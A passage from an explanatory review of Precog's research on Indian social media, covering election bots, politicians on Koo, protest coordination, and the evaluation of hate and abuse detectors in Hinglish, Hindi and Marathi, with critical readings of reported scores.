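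Hitkul and colleagues acknowledged that the examples used to train Botometer came mainly from Western accounts, and called for a check that did not depend on Botometer. Without such a check, the IT-cell explanation remains a guess. The study does not assign the accounts to parties, and the accounts' most distinctive hashtags included #congress, #bjp and #GrowSouthAfrica.

*#ElectionWatch*, by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council in Washington, gives better evidence of automation in a smaller case. It describes small sets of accounts that published thousands of posts an hour on 9 and 10 February 2019. Some promoted hashtags supporting Prime Minister Narendra Modi and others promoted hashtags against him. This supports part of Kumaraguru's claim that organised groups manufacture trends. Neither investigation measured whether the posts changed how anyone voted.

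### Koo and the politicians who used it

The Indian platform Koo opened in March 2020 in Kannada and later added other languages. It grew quickly in early 2021, when Twitter was resisting government orders to block accounts during the farmers' protests and ministers began to promote Koo. For *What's Kooking?*, Singh, Jain and colleagues (2021) collected profiles for about 4.06 million of Koo's reported 4.7 million users between 26 February and 11 March 2021. They started with Koo's official and recommended accounts, then moved on to those accounts' followers and the people they followed, and so on. This method misses users with no connections.

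Hindi accounted for 44.2% of users and 51.2% of posts, English for 23.8% and 26.0%, and Kannada for 17.5% and 11.2%. Verified users who wrote in Hindi and those who wrote in Kannada rarely followed each other, while those who wrote in English had links to both groups. The most-mentioned accounts were those of Republic, a news channel that had an editorial partnership with Koo, and Ravi Shankar Prasad, a minister from the governing Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP). Kisan Ekta Morcha, an account of the farmers protesting against the government, was third.

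In August 2021 Precog published *Challenging big social media, falling to partisanship*, a blog post written with Joyojeet Pal of Microsoft Research India. The researchers searched Koo for 1,408 politicians from the 2019 election data. BJP members made up 79.1% of those they found and wrote 93.41% of the posts, so on average they posted nearly four times as often as politicians from other parties. About 78% of the politicians' posts were near-copies of their tweets, and most appeared on Twitter first.

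These figures show which politicians used Koo, but not that Koo favoured the BJP or that posts there won votes. A near-copy of a tweet may have reached few new readers. The researchers thought that a reputation as one party's platform would put off new users. *How language, culture, and geography shape online dialogue*, a later study by Mekacher, Falkenberg and Baronchelli, dates Koo's closure to July 2024. Koo's founder blamed failed partnership talks with larger internet and media companies, according to Pune Now's *Find out why Koo, that once took Twitter head on in India*.

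During the 2022 state election in Uttar Pradesh, Precog and the University of Michigan examined 10,426 politicians and found that those from more urban and more literate areas were more likely to use Twitter.

### Protest groups and election news

The Citizenship Amendment Act of 2019 gives migrants from six religious groups in three neighbouring countries a faster route to Indian citizenship, but excludes Muslims. Large protests followed, including on Twitter, where the law's supporters responded. Precog lists a 2022 study of both sides, *A Tale of Two Sides*, and a 2024 paper by Kumari, Agrawal and colleagues on coordinated communities and the stories they told about the protests.

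Coordination alone does not show that a campaign is fake. If 500 accounts post the same hashtag within an hour, a party office may have paid for the posts, or a student union may have openly asked its members to post. Researchers need other evidence, such as who owns the accounts, to tell these cases apart. They also need to apply the same test to both sides of a dispute.

*Framing the Fray* (2025), by Chebrolu, Modepalle and colleagues, studies conflict framing in Indian election news. A story has a conflict frame if it presents politics as a fight between opponents. For instance, a report on a speech about irrigation might lead with the speaker's insult to a rival. Counting such stories can show how outlets cover a campaign, but measuring their effect on voters would require data on readers.

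### Repeating the work with less data

The election study relied on free access to Twitter's API. The live feed carried only about 1% of all tweets, so the team also ran searches to collect tweets the feed missed. Twitter ended general free access in 2023, so anyone repeating the study at the next general election, in 2024, would have had to pay or find another source.

Platform data also become less complete over time. The Covid-19 collection behind CoronaBias contains only tweet IDs, so each new team has to fetch the text from the platform, and tweets that users or moderators have since removed cannot be retrieved. Hateful tweets are probably more likely to be removed than harmless ones, so a repeat of the study could find less hate simply because those tweets are missing. Similarly, Gallwitz and Kreil could not inspect 11 of the 132 accounts in their vaccine sample because those accounts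 no longer existed.

New data from X would also come from a service with different rules, and Precog published a paper in 2024 on the effects of looser moderation. Koo has closed, so later research on it depends on data that researchers collected before then.

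## Testing abuse and hate detectors in Indian languages

All the tweets in CoronaBias were in Roman script, so its classifier's score doesn't show how well it would work on Hindi in Devanagari or on Marathi. Precog has also tested detectors on labelled posts in those languages and in Hinglish (code-mixed Hindi and English). It began with Hinglish in 2018.

### Learning Hinglish abuse from English

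Kapoor, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Mind Your Language*, used English tweets to help software recognise abuse in Hinglish, which few researchers had studied. They first replaced each Hindi word with an English one, using a dictionary of about 7,200 word pairs, and used a second list for 209 swear words. They added common spelling variants by hand. "Modiji foreign yatra par hai" became roughly "Mr Modi foreign tour on is", which keeps the Hindi word order.

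The team then represented each word by 100 numbers, learned from the tweets so that words used in similar ways had similar numbers. They trained an LSTM, a neural network that reads words in order and remembers some of what came before, to sort English tweets as offensive, abusive or neither. They then continued the training on HEOT, a collection of Hinglish tweets with the same three labels. This method, called transfer learning, is meant to let the network apply what it learned about abuse in English to Hinglish.

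The finished model sorted 87% of the HEOT tweets correctly, compared with 83% for an earlier system by HEOT's creators and 57% for one designed for English. These figures are hard to interpret because the paper gives neither the size of HEOT nor the share of tweets in each category. The team also did not test a version trained on Hinglish alone, which would have shown how much the English tweets helped. The choice of numbers used to represent words clearly mattered, since accuracy fell to 59% when the team used ready-made ones.

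A dictionary also cannot translate a new insult. One hateful tweet in the paper calls Pakistan "Porkistan", a word that no standard dictionary contains.

### The 2021 contest

HASOC is an annual contest in which teams use the same labelled posts to build software that detects hate speech and offensive content. In 2021, 65 teams took part, according to *Overview of the HASOC Subtrack at FIRE 2021* (Mandl, Modha and colleagues, 2021). *Battling Hateful Content in Indic Languages HASOC '21* (Kadam, Goel and colleagues, 2021) describes the entry from Precog, which came third among the six teams that attempted every task.

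The basic task was to separate "hateful" tweets from the rest. The organisers used the label broadly, for attacks on groups, insults to individuals and swearing aimed at nobody. A harder task, in English and Hindi only, was to tell these three types apart as well. The official macro F1 scores were:

| Task | Precog | Precog's rank | Best team |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, hateful or not | 0.80 | 17th of 56 | 0.83 |
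| Hindi, hateful or not | 0.76 | 9th of 34 | 0.78 |
| Marathi, hateful or not | 0.87 | 5th of 25 | 0.91 |
| English, by type | 0.59 | 21st of 37 | 0.67 |
| Hindi, by type | 0.51 | 8th of 24 | 0.56 |

In its own paper, Precog reports slightly different figures for the first two tasks, 0.79 in English and 0.77 in Hindi. It also reports 0.70 for another task, finding hateful tweets in code-mixed Hindi-English conversations.

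Most of the group's entries used XLM-R, a multilingual model trained on text in 100 languages. For Hindi and Marathi, the team added a small network to detect informative short sequences of words. The team also added two inputs, the share of swear words in a tweet and a score for how positive or negative the tweet was.

### Rare classes, mixed scripts and missing word lists

Sorting Hindi tweets by type was hard partly because some types were rare. The training data had 3,161 harmless tweets but only 654 insults, 566 attacks on groups and 213 cases of plain swearing. If the software scored 0.85 on harmless tweets, a macro F1 of 0.51 would mean it averaged only about 0.40 on the other three categories. The team used a training method that gives more weight to examples the software gets wrong. A similar correction for rare classes made the English results worse.

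Mixed scripts were another suspected cause. XLM-R had learned Hindi mainly from Devanagari text, so the team expected better results if software first converted Roman-script Hindi to Devanagari. The conversion raised macro F1 on the code-mixed conversations only from 0.67 to 0.70, and accuracy from 67.6% to 69.4%.

Later work by the group also found that conversion helps less with real posts. *From Human Judgements to Predictive Models*, the study of how acceptable people find English-Hindi sentences, tested ten language models on both scripts. Conversion reduced the typical error of all ten on computer-generated sentences, but four did slightly worse on tweets after conversion. Tweets contain slang, hashtags and irregular spellings, which conversion software may handle badly.

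Kadam and colleagues found no list of Marathi swear words, so they made one by hand. They credit the extra clues, including this list, with a significant boost, but their results show macro F1 rising only from 0.86 to 0.87. The 0.86 must be wrong if the accuracy reported beside it, 84.2%, is right, because macro F1 cannot exceed accuracy with only two categories. The true gain would then be at least 0.03. Some of it may come from the network the team added in the same comparison.

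The way the Marathi tweets were collected probably also helped the list. Their compilers searched Twitter for 22 common Marathi curse words, along with phrases about politics, entertainment and sport. A list of swear words is well suited to finding abuse in such a collection, but it would be less useful for detecting a politely worded demand to boycott Muslim shops.

In the conversations, a tweet's meaning could depend on the tweet it replied to. "Sahi baat hai" ("That's right") is harmless in reply to a comment about cricket but hateful in reply to a call to drive out a community. Precog therefore gave XLM-R the earlier tweets in the thread along with the reply. Precog did not report a score for replies alone, so the effect of adding context is unknown.

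### Why the scores do not rank languages

The tweets in the contest differed in much more than language, so the results don't establish that Marathi is the easiest of the three languages for software and Hindi the hardest.

About 62% of the English test tweets were hateful by the contest's broad definition, compared with 33% of those in Hindi and Marathi. Nearly half of the hateful English tweets were plain swearing, but only 15% of the hateful Hindi ones were. So a detector could do well in English by recognising obscenities, while in Hindi it had to recognise more insults and attacks on groups.

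The collection methods differed too. For English and Hindi, the organisers started from topics trending during India's second Covid-19 wave, including vaccine shortages and violence after the West Bengal election. They then used a deliberately weak classifier to select tweets that were probably hateful. This produced enough examples for training, but favoured the kinds of hate that earlier software could recognise.

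The labels also varied in reliability. Two annotators agreed on 72% of the Hindi tweets and 69% of the English ones in the basic task, but on only 55% when they sorted English tweets by type. Such disagreement limits how consistently software can match the labels.

A fairer way to study the effect of language is to keep the test fixed and change the training. *One to rule them all* (Bhatia, Bhotia and colleagues, 2021) did this with the same contest data. Training XLM-R on English, Hindi and Marathi together, instead of on each alone, raised its macro F1 from 0.76 to 0.77 in Hindi and from 0.84 to 0.87 in Marathi. The top Marathi team found that earlier training on Hindi helped more than on English. A related language may therefore be a better starting point than English, which *Mind Your Language* had used.

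Testing in Hindi and Marathi leaves out most of India's languages. Mandl and colleagues note that 22 are official. FactDRIL, a dataset of fact-checks collected by Kumaraguru's group, covers more languages, but only one annotator labelled each article outside English and Hindi.

### Newer models and code-mixed text

Precog has also built more basic tools for code-mixed text. In 2018 it published work on identifying the language of each word in Hinglish tweets and on labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on. In 2022 it published HashSet, a dataset for splitting hashtags into words.

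The acceptability study was meant to help researchers generate or select better training sentences. Three Hindi-speaking students rated each sentence from 1 to 5. The best model's typical error was 0.68 points on computer-generated sentences and 0.87 on tweets, while two raters typically differed by about one point. The paper concludes that the models outperformed people, but the comparison favours the models because they predicted the average of three ratings, which varies less than one person's rating. The researchers also removed abusive posts, so the results may not hold for the text moderators have to judge.

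Kodali, Shivkumar and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Multilingual Models to Code-Mixed Tasks via Model Merging*, tested hate detection directly. Labelled Hinglish is scarce, but unlabelled Hinglish is easier to collect. Researchers can let a model read a large amount of it before they train the model on labelled posts. The drawback is that the model may lose some of its grasp of ordinary English and Hindi. Merging tries to avoid this by combining the model's internal numbers from before and after the extra reading:

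merged = original + λ × (adapted − original)

Setting λ to 0 gives the original model, and setting it to 1 gives the adapted one. The team chose λ by testing on a separate set of posts, then trained the merged model on the labelled posts.

On a collection of 4,575 Hinglish posts, merging raised XLM-R's F1 for hate detection from 0.71 to 0.73. The average over repeated runs rose only from 0.70 to 0.71, less than the merged model's variation between runs. The gain was clearer for Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model from Meta, whose average rose from 0.67 to 0.70.

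The researchers also asked Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model, whether each comment was hate speech, without training it on the task. It scored 0.52, or up to 0.57 with labelled examples in the prompt. The model is from 2024, so these scores are a poor guide to current models. The prompt also didn't define "hate speech", so mismatches with the annotators' labels could reflect a different definition of hate rather than a misreading of the comments.

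Tests on other language pairs covered only sentiment (whether a post was positive or negative, for example). XLM-R scored 0.61 on Tamil-English posts after training on Hindi-English ones, compared with 0.52 after training on English alone. Adding the unlabelled Hindi-English text lowered the Tamil-English score to 0.59.

### Do language models follow a definition of hate?

A platform might give a language model its written rules in the hope of solving the problem of definitions. *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* (Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues, 2025) tested how closely four models follow such instructions. One of the datasets, HateXplain, contains English posts labelled as hate speech, offensive or normal. The researchers scored the models from −1 to 1, where 0 is no better than chance.

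Adding a definition of each label raised GPT-4's score on HateXplain from 0.33 to 0.36 and Llama 3's from 0.14 to 0.23. The team then swapped the definitions, so that "normal" might be paired with the definition of hate speech. GPT-4 scored 0.42 with the correct definitions and averaged 0.27 with the swapped ones.

A model that fully followed the swapped definitions should have scored zero or lower against the original labels. GPT-4 therefore seems to have relied heavily on what it had already learned about the labels. This matters for a platform whose rules differ from common usage, for instance on caste insults. The models are now old and the posts were in English, so the experiment would need repeating with current models and posts in Indian languages.

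### Memes, trolling and machine-written Hindi

A meme can combine an ordinary photograph with an ordinary phrase to make an insult that neither contains by itself. *Just KIDDIN*, a 2025 preprint on Precog's publication list, uses knowledge infusion and distillation to detect indecent memes. Knowledge infusion gives the software background facts it may need to interpret a meme, and distillation trains a model to imitate another, usually larger one.

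*Detecting Trolling Prone Images on Instagram*, from 2019, is about identifying pictures likely to attract trolling. A platform could use these predictions to watch the replies or warn the person posting. It could also misuse them by showing the picture to fewer people, which would penalise the target of the abuse.

This is the closest the group's work on images comes to cyberbullying. The word doesn't appear in any of the titles on the group's list. *AbuseAnalyzer* (2020) predicts the severity and target of abuse, but in posts on Gab, an American platform. Bullying usually involves repeated attacks on the same person, so software that judges one post at a time can miss it. For example, a classmate may be the target of twenty mild jokes that each look harmless.

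*Counter Turing Test*, a 2024 paper, examines detectors for AI-written Hindi and ranks language models by how detectable their Hindi is. Such detectors could help expose a campaign that generates thousands of posts with AI. But they do not detect whether a post is false or abusive, and people also use AI to translate or tidy up honest messages.

### From a test set to a live platform

The contest's test sets contained far more hate than a platform's ordinary traffic probably does. Suppose a detector catches 75% of hateful posts and wrongly flags 15% of harmless ones. On a test set that is one-third hateful, its macro F1 would be about 0.80, and 71% of its flags would be correct. But if only 100 of 10,000 posts were hateful, it would catch 75 of them and wrongly flag 1,485 harmless posts, so fewer than one flag in twenty would be correct. If the platform automatically removed every flagged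 post, most of the posts it removed would be harmless.

None of these tests covered what happens after a post is removed. A useful appeal would require a reason for the removal and a reviewer who understands the post's language and context. In 2023 Precog published work on explaining hate-speech predictions by tracing them back through the model's layers to its input. Such an explanation could show a moderator that the model flagged a post because of a slur the author had quoted to condemn it.

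Language also changes after researchers collect their data. Precog added posts from earlier HASOC contests to its English training data, but this did not improve the results and made the sorting of posts by type worse, which the team blamed on differences between the datasets in how common each type was. Mandl and colleagues cite experiments in which performance fell by more than 30% when researchers trained a detector on one dataset and tested it on another. New nicknames for a community would add to the problem, because users can invent them faster than annotators can label them.

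Some of the most dangerous posts contain no hateful language. The rumours about child kidnappers that led to mob killings, for instance, did not need slurs to be dangerous. *HarmPot* (2024), a labelling scheme designed for Indian posts, rates a text's potential to cause physical or sexual violence from 0 to 3, whether or not the text is hateful. Annotators also record the circumstances, such as a riot, an election or a religious festival. Their ratings are predictions, and checking them would require records of which posts preceded violence.
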